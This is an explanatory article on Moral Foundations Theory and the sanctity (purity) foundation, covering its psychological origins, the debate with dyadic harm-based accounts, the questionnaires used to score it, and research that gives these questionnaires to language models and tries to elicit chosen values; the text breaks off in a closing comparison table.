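# Moral Foundations Questionnaires and the Sanctity Dimension in Language Models

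## What are moral foundations, and what is it to elicit a value from a language model?

Moral Foundations Theory is an account, from social psychology, of what people treat as right and wrong. According to the theory, human morality grows out of a small set of intuitive concerns, called foundations. The best-known version lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity is the concern with purity, the sacred and degradation. People show this concern when they recoil from the mishandling of a corpse, even though the act hurts nobody.

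Psychologists use questionnaires to estimate how much weight a person gives to each foundation. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same questionnaires to language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers use the scores to learn which values a model expresses when nobody asks it for any in particular. Others try to make a model express a chosen value, such as sanctity, and use the scores to check whether they succeeded.

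### The theory and its five foundations

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) begins its history of the theory with Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality. Kohlberg gave young people dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should break into a pharmacy to steal the drug that would save his wife, and studied how their answers changed with age. He concluded that morality is one thing, and that moral development everywhere is a growing understanding of justice. Carol Gilligan objected that care for others does not reduce to justice. Richard Shweder, drawing on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, thought justice and care together covered only the part of morality that secular Western societies talk about most. He described two further moral languages, one of community and duty, and one of divinity, in which people speak of purity, sin and the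 protection of something divine in each person.

Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, looked for a common core of morality by comparing five works: two on what all human societies share, two on how moralities differ, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations that, according to these authors, people or chimpanzees react to with approval or disapproval, and gave each item one vote per author who mentioned it. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy got all five votes. Purity did not, but Haidt and Joseph added it on the strength of other research, including their own. They called it an odd corner of moral life for modern Westerners, who tend to think that morality is only about how we treat other people. Their 2004 list had four entries. Loyalty to one's group appears only in a note, as the best candidate for a fifth, although Graham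 and colleagues later credited the 2004 paper with all five.

Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims, and accept that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one of them failed.

According to moral foundations theory, moral judgements mostly arrive as quick feelings of approval or disapproval, and people look for reasons afterwards. Haidt and Joseph give the example of American college students who were interviewed about someone who eats their own dead pet dog. The students admitted to a flash of disgust and then struggled to justify it. A questionnaire is therefore a slightly awkward instrument for the theory, because it collects people's considered descriptions of themselves, while the theory is about their reactions before they reflect.

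Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience", which leaves plenty of room for learning. They cite a 1988 experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake. One viewing was enough to make them afraid of snakes, but a video of an adult frightened by plastic flowers didn't make them afraid of flowers. Evolution had prepared the monkeys to learn one fear and not the other. Graham and colleagues think that children, likewise, learn revenge readily and are hard to teach to love their enemies.

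Culture then revises this first draft. A girl raised in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders and to gods, and as an adult she shows deference without thinking about it, while a girl raised in a secular American household starts with the same readiness but may never develop the habit. Sanctity seems to vary with culture more than the other foundations do. In the study behind the newest version of the questionnaire, it was the foundation most strongly related to cultural differences, and people in less Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies endorsed it more, according to PsyPost's news report *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

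The remaining claim is that morality is plural, because our ancestors faced several recurrent problems and no single mechanism would have solved them all. The table follows Graham and colleagues' table and uses their distinction between original triggers, which a foundation evolved to detect, and current triggers, which set it off today.

| Foundation | Problem for our ancestors | Original trigger | Current trigger |
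| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Protecting children | One's own child in distress | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation | A vending machine that keeps the money |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A threat to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
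| Sanctity | Avoiding communicable disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour seen as deviant |

Moral foundations theory explains sanctity as an evolved response to the threat of disease. In this account, early humans were exposed to parasites and infection as they came down from the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. Those who felt disgust at likely sources of disease stayed healthier than those who had to judge each case by smell and taste. Over time, cultures built rules about food, sex, hygiene and the dead on that disgust. Psychologists dispute whether a single concern can explain reactions to both rotting meat and immigration.

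Graham and colleagues expected their list of foundations to change, and wrote that there may be 74, 27, or only five. The 2023 revision of the questionnaire splits fairness in two, bringing the total to six.

Graham and colleagues call their project descriptive rather than normative, because they want to explain what people moralize, not establish what is right. Scoring high on sanctity does not make a person better or worse than someone who scores low. Haidt and Joseph point out that adults can teach racism by triggering disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness, as Hitler did with the Jews.

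### Individualizing foundations, binding foundations and politics

Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because they hold groups together. This grouping is central to the claim about politics that made the theory famous. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, argued that conservatives have many moral concerns that liberals do not recognize as moral. Graham, Haidt and Nosek gave the claim its standard form in 2009, using large samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. In that form, the claim is that liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations about equally rather than favoring sanctity over care.

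Much of the early evidence came from one website, YourMorals.org, whose visitors chose to take part. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and asked participants to place themselves politically. The analysis covered 89 samples and 605 effect sizes (measures of how closely a foundation score is associated with political position), from 33,804 independent participants and a further 192,870 from YourMorals. The basic pattern of association between foundation scores and political position held, but the YourMorals effects looked inflated compared with those from the independent samples, partly because visitors to the site were more interested in politics. The strength of the association also varied moderately from sample to sample.

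The association with politics also varied with the wording of the political question. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, notes that in the pooled data sanctity was more closely associated with politics when people placed themselves between "liberal" and "conservative", and care was when the scale ran between "left" and "right". In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives with little interest in politics did not differ at all, and that the review had no samples from China, India or any African country. Castilla-Estévez's later meta-analysis of 96,851 people outside the United States partly fills that gap. It found associations of about the same size overall, and weaker ones in more traditional and group-oriented cultures.

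The pattern is real, but smaller and less widespread than people first thought. This matters for language models because researchers often describe a model's scores as "liberal" or "conservative" by comparing them with human averages. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) did so for GPT-3 and PaLM, long-outdated models from OpenAI and Google. One of its reference groups was 7,226 American college students who had answered the questionnaire through YourMorals. If liberals and conservatives differ more on that site than elsewhere, the students' averages somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

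### What happens when a language model answers a question

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer made of the tokens *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

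The program usually samples tokens, meaning it picks them at random in proportion to their probabilities or an adjusted version of them. The same questionnaire item can therefore get a 4 on one run and a 2 on the next. Researchers can repeat the item many times and count the ratings. If the company that runs the model discloses token probabilities, they can read how likely each rating is directly from those.

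Abdulhai and colleagues used the first approach. They asked each question 50 times, repeating the instructions each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and kept the most common rating. This discards the variation between runs, so a model that answers 5 in 26 runs and 0 in the other 24 gets the same score as a model that answers 5 every time.

A model's training also affects how it responds. A base model has learned only to continue text like that in its training data, so it may follow a questionnaire item with another item or with something else entirely. An instruction-tuned model, the kind chatbots run on, has been trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, and often then on people's ratings of its answers. This extra training makes the answers usable but can also shift the values in them, so an instruction-tuned model's score reflects the choices of the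 company that tuned it as well as the text it learned from.

Finally, a prompt can assign a persona, a description of who the model should answer as. One persona in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments is just the sentence "You are politically liberal." A model's default profile is its set of scores when the prompt assigns no persona or value.

### Measuring a default and eliciting a target

A researcher measures a model's default profile by giving it the questionnaire and the instructions for filling it in, with nothing that favours one answer over another. To elicit a value, the researcher chooses a target, such as sanctity, and looks for something that makes the model express it. Elicitation fails if the model does not express the target value, but no particular default profile would count as a failure.

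Abdulhai and colleagues first recorded the defaults, then tried prompts on one version of GPT-3 until they found, for each foundation, the prompt that raised its score furthest above those of the other foundations. Next, they gave the model a conversation in which it had to decide how much to donate to Save the Children, 20 times per prompt. It gave 39% less with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt. The elicited value did carry over to another task, but not in the direction the word "care" would suggest.

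Later work treats the theory more plainly as a list of targets. *IROTE* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for eliciting values with a short first-person text in the prompt. It uses the term "trait system" for any established psychological scheme whose dimensions a model can be made to express. It covers three such systems: Moral Foundations Theory, with its five foundations; Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, with ten broad motives such as security, tradition and hedonism; and the Big Five, with personality dimensions including extraversion and neuroticism.

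Moral foundations theory describes sanctity in people as a readiness to react, left over from a long struggle with parasites. A language model has no such history, so Bai and colleagues carry over only the description of sanctity as purity, temperance, spirituality and chastity. They acknowledge this in a footnote, where they set aside psychology's definitions and define traits as "behavioral and motivational properties desirable for LLMs". The theory gives no reason to want more sanctity in anyone, so someone has to choose what is desirable in a model.

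Elicitation also changes the scoring. For each questionnaire item, Bai and colleagues set one end of the rating scale as the answer that fits the target value, then convert the model's distance from that end into a score out of 10. A 9 for sanctity therefore measures how closely the model's answers matched the target, not how much weight the model gives sanctity by default. In symbols, default answers *y* to a task *x* are drawn from p(y | x), while elicitation adds a text *e* to the prompt and draws answers from p(y | x, e). The aim is to find an *e* that makes the target value visible in the answers across many different tasks, of which a questionnaire is only one.

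Researchers can look for a language model's values in at least three kinds of response. In self-report, the model rates general statements about what matters morally. In the judgement of cases, it rates how wrong the act in a short scene is, and the researcher infers its values from which acts it rates as wrong. In written text, it produces a story or finishes a sentence, and a person or a classifier (a program trained to sort texts) decides which values the text expresses or violates.

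In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had people label the moral content of 3,000 tweets. They used separate labels for the virtue and the vice of each foundation, because a tweet that condemns harm may not express care for anybody. They also asked models to assign the labels, and the models did badly. This task tests whether a model recognizes a moral concern in someone else's words, and a model could do well on it without giving that concern any weight in its own writing.

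A model can score well on a questionnaire and still write text that violates the values it endorsed. Bai and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on the 2023 questionnaire and on MoralPrompt, a set of 2,397 openings designed to draw out continuations that violate a given foundation. With no elicitation, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 8.00 out of 10 on the questionnaire, and a classifier judged 65% of its continuations to be violations. One of the methods, ICDPO, puts example answers in the prompt and keeps the response whose probability they raise most. It raised the questionnaire score to 9.43, the highest of any method with this model, but it also raised the violation rate to 74%, again the highest. These figures cover all the foundations together, not sanctity alone. Bai and colleagues call this sort of result superficial elicitation, meaning that the model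 gives the right answers about a value but its writing does not improve.

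## What is sanctity, and is it a single moral concern?

Psychologists got the idea of sanctity from anthropology. In 1987 Richard Shweder and two colleagues reported what people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago had told them about right and wrong. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) recounts the finding that became influential. Both groups condemned unjustified violence, but only the Brahmins of Bhubaneswar condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. They explained this judgment in terms of polluting the soul and defiling the body.

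Shweder called the moral language behind such explanations the ethic of divinity, and set it beside an ethic of community and an ethic of autonomy, which concerns harm and individual rights. Under the ethic of divinity, people can do wrong by degrading themselves, even when they are alone and nobody is hurt. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) gave participants a working definition in which a person commits a divinity violation by disrespecting the sacredness of God, or by bringing impurity or degradation on themselves or others. Haidt and his co-authors later turned this ethic into the sanctity foundation.

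The dispute about harm began immediately. Elliot Turiel, a psychologist who defined morality as a matter of justice, rights and welfare, and two colleagues argued that Indians and Americans might disagree only about the facts. In one of Shweder's examples, a widow eats fish. The rule against this looked arbitrary to Americans, but people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish excites a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Anyone who believes this can condemn her for harming him. The chicken example has the same weakness, because the Brahmins thought the son's meal kept his father's soul from reaching the afterlife.

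### Stories with no victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to avoid this problem by writing stories that would offend people in both the United States and Brazil but in which nobody was harmed. Three were meant to provoke disgust. A family eats its own dog after a car has killed it, a man has sex with a dead supermarket chicken and then cooks and eats it, and a brother and sister secretly kiss each other on the mouth. Two more stories were about disrespect. In one, a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In the other, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week but doesn't keep his promise.

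They interviewed 360 people in 12 groups of 30: adults and children, of high and low socioeconomic status, in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poor northeast. After each story the interviewer asked, among other things, whether anyone was hurt and whether seeing the act would bother the participant. The two most important questions were whether someone should stop or punish the actor, and whether the act would be a bad custom in a country where people often did it. A person who says yes to both is treating the act as a moral wrong, like murder, rather than as bad manners. The table gives the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories.

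| Adults | Would stop or punish the actor | Call the act wrong in any country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recife, low status | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, high status | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, low status | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 19% | 14% |

Class made more difference than country. The high-status adults were all university students, and those in Philadelphia had more in common with those in Brazil than with poorer people in their own city. The groups also differed in race, religion and schooling, so nobody can tell from this study which difference was responsible.

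Turiel's theory predicts that the people who condemned these acts would be those who saw a victim. Adults named a victim in 38% of cases, but the victim was usually the actor, who might feel guilty or fall ill. They named someone else in only 13% of cases. Neither city nor class significantly affected how often people saw harm. When Haidt and colleagues excluded every case that a person had called harmful or inoffensive, the gap between the classes remained. In the groups that mostly moralized the stories, people's answers about whether the act would bother them matched their judgment of whether it was universally wrong in 70% of cases, while their answers about whether it caused harm matched that judgment in 56%. In the permissive groups, harm was the better predictor, matching in 66% of cases compared with 55% for being bothered.

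So people moralize acts that they themselves call harmless, but it is less clear whether sanctity is the reason. When adults explained their judgements, only 12% of the explanations referred to disgust, sin, human dignity or the natural order, and these were the most common kind only for the chicken story. Poorer adults more often talked about respect and duty, and some repeated the rule, for example that it's wrong to eat your dog.

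### From rotten meat to the soul

The usual evolutionary explanation of sanctity begins with disease, but it must also account for chastity, temperance and the sacred. Rozin and colleagues describe how disgust might have expanded to cover such concerns. In their account, other animals have distaste, which makes them reject bad food, while humans have "core disgust", which protects the mouth from contamination. Disgust then spread to reminders that we are animals, including sex, eating, defecation and hygiene, and cultures wrote rules about these into their moral codes, as in the Book of Leviticus.

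That brings in chastity, since such codes regulate sex along with other bodily functions. Temperance follows if people come to see all appetite as the animal part of themselves, which the soul ought to govern. Gray and colleagues describe practices in which holiness spreads by contact, like an infection. Peruvian chiefs, for instance, took off their sandals before stepping on the soil around sacred idols, because contact would have made the sandals unfit for daily use.

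This account is plausible, but the evidence for its beginning is much stronger than the evidence for its end. In the 1999 experiments, students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima read descriptions of wrongs and matched each one to a face or to the word "contempt", "anger" or "disgust". Rozin and colleagues expected contempt for violations of community, anger for violations of autonomy and disgust for violations of divinity. On average, the American students matched divinity violations to a disgusted face 71% of the time and to the word "disgust" 79% of the time. The Japanese students did so 53% and 46% of the time.

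Only five of the acts were divinity violations, though, and three of those were eating rotten meat, touching a corpse and biting into an apple with a worm in it. These three are disgusting whether or not they are wrong. All 20 Americans in the word group chose "disgust" for the rotten meat. But when other American students sorted the same acts by the ethic they violated, only 11% put the rotten meat under divinity. Rozin and colleagues comment that most of these students put such acts in the nonmoral category.

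Royzman and colleagues, in *CAD or MAD?* (2014), repeated the test with divinity violations that involved no pathogens. They found little evidence of disgust, and the predominant response was anger. Researchers have also tried to make people feel disgust before they judge something unrelated, for instance with a foul smell. Landy and Goodwin pooled such experiments in 2015 and found that the effect on moral judgement was tiny, perhaps nonexistent. Disgust clearly responds to contamination, but the evidence for a special tie to the sacred is much weaker, and the case for sanctity as one evolved mechanism depends heavily on that tie.

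### Does every wrong have a victim?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein have revived Turiel's objection in a stronger form. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) hold that people condemn an act largely to the extent that they perceive harm in it. By harm they mean an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, which they write as A → P. Perceived harm comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. Seeing an act as harmful leads people to judge it immoral, and judging an act immoral leads them to look for a victim, a cycle Schein and Gray call the dyadic loop. They deny that people intuitively see any wrong as harmless.

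This theory can explain a conservative's objection to a sexual practice without a sanctity foundation. Schein and Gray argue in their SPSP post, *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, that conservatives moralize sex and religion because they see them as sources of harm. After they made the argument in the *New York Times*, a Southern Baptist preacher wrote to thank them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because it thought gay marriage was harmful.

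In five experiments, Gray, Schein and Ward found that supposedly victimless wrongs led people to perceive victims, brought ideas of harm to mind and made people see more suffering (*The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, 2014). People saw victims even when they had to answer quickly. If they were only inventing a victim to justify a feeling, as Haidt suspected, they should have needed time to do it. The people who told Haidt's interviewers that nobody was hurt might therefore have sensed harm at first and still said, after thinking about it, that there was no victim.

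In three studies, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that disgusting acts seemed immoral to the extent that they seemed harmful (*Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*). The link between disgust and condemnation often disappeared once they accounted for perceived harm. Gray and Schein make a similar point about genetically modified food in *No Absolutism Here* (2016). Perceived harm predicted opposition better than disgust did, even in data from the researchers who had described most opponents of such food as absolutists who don't care about consequences.

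Results like these cannot tell us which came first, the harm or the condemnation. Suppose disgust alone causes condemnation, with a correlation of 0.6, and people who condemn an act then infer that it must be harmful, with a correlation of 0.9. Disgust and perceived harm will correlate at 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a researcher now predicts condemnation from disgust and harm together, the standardized coefficient for disgust is

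(0.6 − 0.9 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.16.

The figure drops from 0.60 to 0.16, which could easily be mistaken for zero in a small sample, even though harm causes none of the condemnation in this example. Both camps accept that people infer harm in this way. Haidt and colleagues proposed in 1993 that condemnation may sometimes lead people to find harm after the fact, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto write on the SPSP blog that they "like and accept" the claim that people fill in missing victims.

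Haidt, Graham and Ditto argue that the strong version of the dyadic theory reduces all of morality to harm, but that Gray and his colleagues' experiments test only whether harm is more important or comes to mind more easily than other concerns. Haidt had been making that weaker claim about educated Westerners since 1993. The three concede that harm is the most common moral concern in Western cultures, and that they had sometimes given the impression that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life. They also think the dyadic account leaves unexplained why a conservative might see harm in the private burning of a flag when a liberal sees none.

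Suicide became a test case because the person who acts is also the person who dies. In a first study, Rottman, Kelemen and Young had American adults read obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong participants thought homicide was, but not how wrong they thought suicide was. Participants condemned suicide more if they believed it tainted the soul, or if the obituaries disgusted them more. Gray replied that harm did predict those judgements, and Rottman, Kelemen and Young (2014) answered him in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide*.

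These data are also correlational, but they help show what the two sides disagree about. Rottman and colleagues regard a tainted soul as impure, while a dyadic theorist can call it damaged, with the soul as the patient in A → P. Haidt, Graham and Ditto object to treating impurity as "just soul-harm" in this way. If any kind of degradation counts as harm, examples like suicide no longer count against the dyadic theory, but the theory also becomes less informative.

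### Strange scenarios and mild ones

Gray also objected to the scenarios used in these studies. Psychologists had studied harm with scenarios about murder and abuse, and sanctity with scenarios about eating dogs and having sex with chickens. In *Impure or Just Weird?*, Gray and Keeney (2015) found that the sanctity scenarios were weirder and less severe. If an experiment finds that people judge sanctity and harm differently, for instance by caring less about the actor's intent when judging sanctity, the difference might come from sanctity itself or from comparing strange, minor acts with familiar, severe ones.

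Jesse Graham, one of the founders of Moral Foundations Theory, replied in *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment* (2015). He took the worry about confounds seriously but did not accept that it explained away the differences between harm and sanctity. To explain them away, a critic has to show that the scenarios differ in weirdness, and also that judgments of harm and sanctity are alike once weirdness and severity are held constant.

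One later result is hard to explain by weirdness. Rottman and Young (2019) varied the frequency and magnitude of transgressions, which strongly affected judgements of violence and maltreatment but had relatively little effect on judgements of sacrilege and deviant sex. Repeating an odd act doesn't make it a different kind of act, so it is hard to see why its oddness would make the number of times matter less. The result makes more sense if people think of sanctity as they think of contamination, where a little can spoil the whole. Severity could still account for some of the result if none of the sanctity violations seemed very bad in the first place.

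### Nine meanings of one word

Many psychologists call this foundation purity. To find out what they mean by the word, Gray and colleagues collected 158 papers from 1990 to 2019 that defined moral purity, 135 of which also measured it, and sorted the definitions and measures into nine meanings. The counts below come from their paper, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, and most of the papers they collected appear in more than one row.

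| Meaning | Papers, of 158 | Example from the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever elicits disgust | 137 | Doing something disgusting |
| Avoiding pathogens | 129 | Eating rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 124 | An incestuous relationship |
| Keeping to the natural order | 87 | Doing something unnatural |
| Respecting God | 81 | Following religious beliefs |
| Spiritual integrity | 79 | Signing a paper that sells one's soul |
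| Self-control | 40 | Controlling one's desires |
| Not being immoral in general | 37 | Remembering an unethical deed |
| Not thinking immoral thoughts | 24 | Meditating to keep the mind pure |

On average, a paper's definition used three or four of these meanings. In 116 papers, the definition and the measure did not fully match. For example, a psychologist might define purity in terms of the soul but then ask people about germs. About three quarters of the definitions contrasted purity with harm, explicitly or by implication. Gray and colleagues think this is why there are so many meanings. Saying what something is not, as in "not a cat", leaves open what it is.

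Other moral words may be just as loose, so Gray and colleagues also compare purity with other moral concerns. American participants rated how similar commonly used scenarios were to one another. The purity scenarios averaged 2.27, against 2.76 for harm and 2.89 for loyalty, and they also fit their own definition less well. In other research, ratings of an act's impurity and its harmfulness correlated above 0.86, which Gray and colleagues take as a sign that people are not rating two different things.

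Gray and colleagues favour the dyadic theory and sorted the definitions themselves, but they published all the definitions so that others could check, and they say that someone else might reasonably count more or fewer than nine meanings. If culture adds current triggers to the original ones, one would also expect roughly this kind of mixture, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto say that they never claimed a sealed-off module for each foundation. But almost any collection of acts could fit this defence, and Gray and colleagues warn that a researcher can always answer a failed prediction about purity by picking different acts.

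Brain imaging offers evidence that doesn't depend on definitions. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged short scenes, each of which violated one foundation or a mere convention. Moral violations of every kind engaged regions that people use to think about other minds, as one would expect if moral judgement has a common core. But the pattern of activity across the cortex also differed between foundations. That counts against the idea that people process sanctity and harm identically. It is weaker evidence for a sanctity mechanism, because scenes about bodies and scenes about cruelty make readers picture different things, which would produce different brain activity in any case.

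Gray and colleagues also say that purity is mixed up with politics and religion, so a sanctity score might mainly identify devout conservatives. An earlier paper, *Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too* (Frimer, Tell and Haidt, 2015), describes a case that complicates this claim. Climbers had drilled bolts into Cerro Torre, a peak in Patagonia, and liberals condemned this as a desecration although it harmed nobody. Liberals may hold different things sacred, in which case a psychologist who asks only about chastity and God will miss those things. A dyadic theorist could still reply that these liberals saw the mountain as the victim.

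### Pleasure and self-control

Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023), in *Moral Disciplining*, set out to explain why many societies have condemned drink, gluttony, masturbation, immodest dress and even music and dancing, and have praised fasting and piety. The condemned behaviors need not hurt anyone, and a theory about germs does little to explain why people would condemn dancing.

Their explanation is that cooperating benefits people in the long run, but only if they can pass up the immediate gain from cheating, so we want partners with self-control. People believe that drunkenness and wild dancing stir up impulses that lead to violence or adultery, and that giving in to harmless appetites makes harmful ones harder to resist. They condemn these pleasures because they expect them to make cheating more likely. They see fasting and regular prayer as training in self-control. John Harvey Kellogg,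 the doctor behind the cereal brand, would probably have agreed. Gray and colleagues quote his warning that impure acts, including lustful thoughts, "dethrone the mind", and mention his belief that cornflakes would stave off sexual urges.

In Fitouchi, André and Baumard's account, as in the dyadic theory, moral judgments ultimately concern other people's welfare, but the person judging can admit that the act itself has no victim. The account explains judgments about temperance and chastity well, perhaps better than disgust does. However, it was not meant to explain reactions to rotting meat, and drilling into a mountain has no obvious connection with appetite. Only 40 of the 158 papers on purity mentioned self-control. If Fitouchi, André and Baumard are right, the sanctity foundation probably combines two separate concerns, because people value restraint as a sign of a good partner but avoid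 contamination for other reasons.

### A flag cut into rags

In one story, a woman cleans her bathroom with her old flag. The story is a good test case for sanctity because many people hold a flag sacred and she does it in private. Haidt and colleagues classed it as disrespect, closer to Shweder's ethic of community than to his ethic of divinity, so loyalty may matter here as much as sanctity.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that people who revere the flag will condemn a woman who cuts one up and scrubs a toilet with the rags, even after they agree that nobody is hurt. If ideas of pollution contribute to that judgment, people should mind less if she uses the rags to polish silver.

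Under the dyadic theory, how strongly people condemn the act should depend on how much they think it harms a victim, whether that is the country, its veterans or the flag. Someone who becomes convinced that nobody suffers should start to find the act acceptable.

If Gray and Keeney's objection is right, the flag story should produce no distinctive pattern of judgement when compared with an equally odd and trivial act that does hurt someone.

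The self-control account fits this case least well, because the woman isn't indulging an appetite and is, if anything, being thrifty. The account can still treat reverence as a form of discipline. If it does, people who condemn her should also expect her to be unreliable about other duties.

In the 1993 interviews, at most 20% of adults named any victim in the flag story, counting the woman herself, while 34% wanted someone to stop or punish her. At least 14% therefore condemned her without naming a victim. The dyadic theory has trouble explaining this, unless people sense harm that they cannot put into words. Some people said that the flag was harmed, and one child who condemned the woman suggested, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. Disgust does not explain such judgments well either. When Rozin and colleagues asked about burning a flag, 60% of the Americans chose an angry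 face.

Among poorer adults in Recife, 63% would have stopped or punished the woman with the rags, while none of the Philadelphia students would have. Across the five stories, the Recife group saw harm in 40% of cases and the students in 28%, and the differences between cities and classes were not statistically significant. A dyadic theorist would expect a much larger gap between the two groups.

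## How do questionnaires turn sanctity into a number?

Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 360 people one at a time about a cut-up flag. Psychologists who want to compare thousands of people use questionnaires, which are quicker. They write a few short items about each foundation, have people rate them on a numbered scale and average the ratings for each foundation. The sanctity score therefore depends heavily on which sanctity items the psychologists chose.

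### The MFQ-30

The older of the two main questionnaires is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ-30) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). Graham, Nosek, Haidt and colleagues published the evidence for it in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011).

In the relevance part of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). Three considerations measure sanctity: whether someone violated standards of purity and decency, did something disgusting, or acted in a way that God would approve of. In the judgement part, people rate statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sanctity statements are that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed", that some acts are wrong because they are "unnatural", and that chastity is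 an important virtue.

The other four foundations also have three items in each part, which makes 30. Each part also includes an unscored catch item, bringing the total to 32. One asks about whether someone was good at math, and the other states that it is better to do good than to do bad. A person who rates mathematical skill as extremely relevant to right and wrong probably isn't reading the questions, so researchers can exclude them.

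If *r₁* to *r₆* are a person's ratings of the six sanctity items, then

sanctity score = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆) / 6,

which runs from 0 to 5. Some researchers number the six options from 1 to 6 instead. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* does this and reports an average of 3.28 for the binding foundations, which would be 2.28 on the usual scale. A reader who missed the difference would think these participants cared a good deal more about loyalty, authority and sanctity than they did.

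The developers intended the judgement part to add concrete cases to the abstract considerations in the relevance part. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that most of the judgement items are general statements too. This is true of the sanctity items. They do not specify which acts are disgusting or unnatural, so two people can both strongly agree with the same item while one is thinking of incest and the other of genetically modified crops.

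### The MFQ-2

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced the questionnaire, mainly because critics had complained that its fairness items neglected equality and because several of its scales worked poorly outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They wrote 116 new items and tested them in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 200 in each. They kept 36 items, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, as the sanctity scale is still called.

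Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance part because its items lowered the reliability of the scales and some researchers had been using that part alone. People now rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Atari and colleagues also wrote items about emotional reactions, because the theory holds that moral judgement begins with quick feelings.

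Three of the final sanctity items are of this kind. In them, the respondent admires people who stay virgins until marriage, gets upset when people use foul language, and would feel uneasy about an acquaintance with an "unusual but harmless sexual fetish". The other three are claims that chastity is an important virtue, that people should treat the body like a temple, and that they should prefer natural medicines to chemically identical synthetic ones. The medicine item isolates a concern with naturalness, because if the chemicals are the same, the natural version can't be safer.

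### The Moral Foundations Vignettes

Both questionnaires rely mostly on people's general descriptions of what they value. In *Moral foundations vignettes*, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015) instead wrote short scenes, each showing someone violating one foundation. In one sanctity scene, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it; in another, a morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body. Respondents rate how wrong each act is, and their average rating across the sanctity scenes is their sanctity score. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, which used Polish versions of the instruments, had participants rate the scenes from 1 to 5. It sorted the scenes into seven categories, so a profile from the vignettes does not exactly match one from either questionnaire.

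Clifford and colleagues kept the scenes similar in sentence structure and complexity. As *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* explains, they also avoided references to particular social groups. Leaving out such references helps political research, because a conservative who rates an item about God or the army may be expressing support for a group as well as a moral concern.

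The vignettes also have weaknesses. They measure only condemnation, so a respondent who values chastity cannot say so. The frozen chicken vignette is open to Gray and Keeney's objection that psychologists' sanctity scenarios are strange as well as impure. And a respondent who rates the morgue scene as very wrong may be thinking of the dead person's family.

### What the items cover

| Part of sanctity | MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 | Vignettes |
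| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chastity and sex | 1 item | 3 items | Scenes of deviant sex |
| Disgust | 2 items | None | Central to many scenes |
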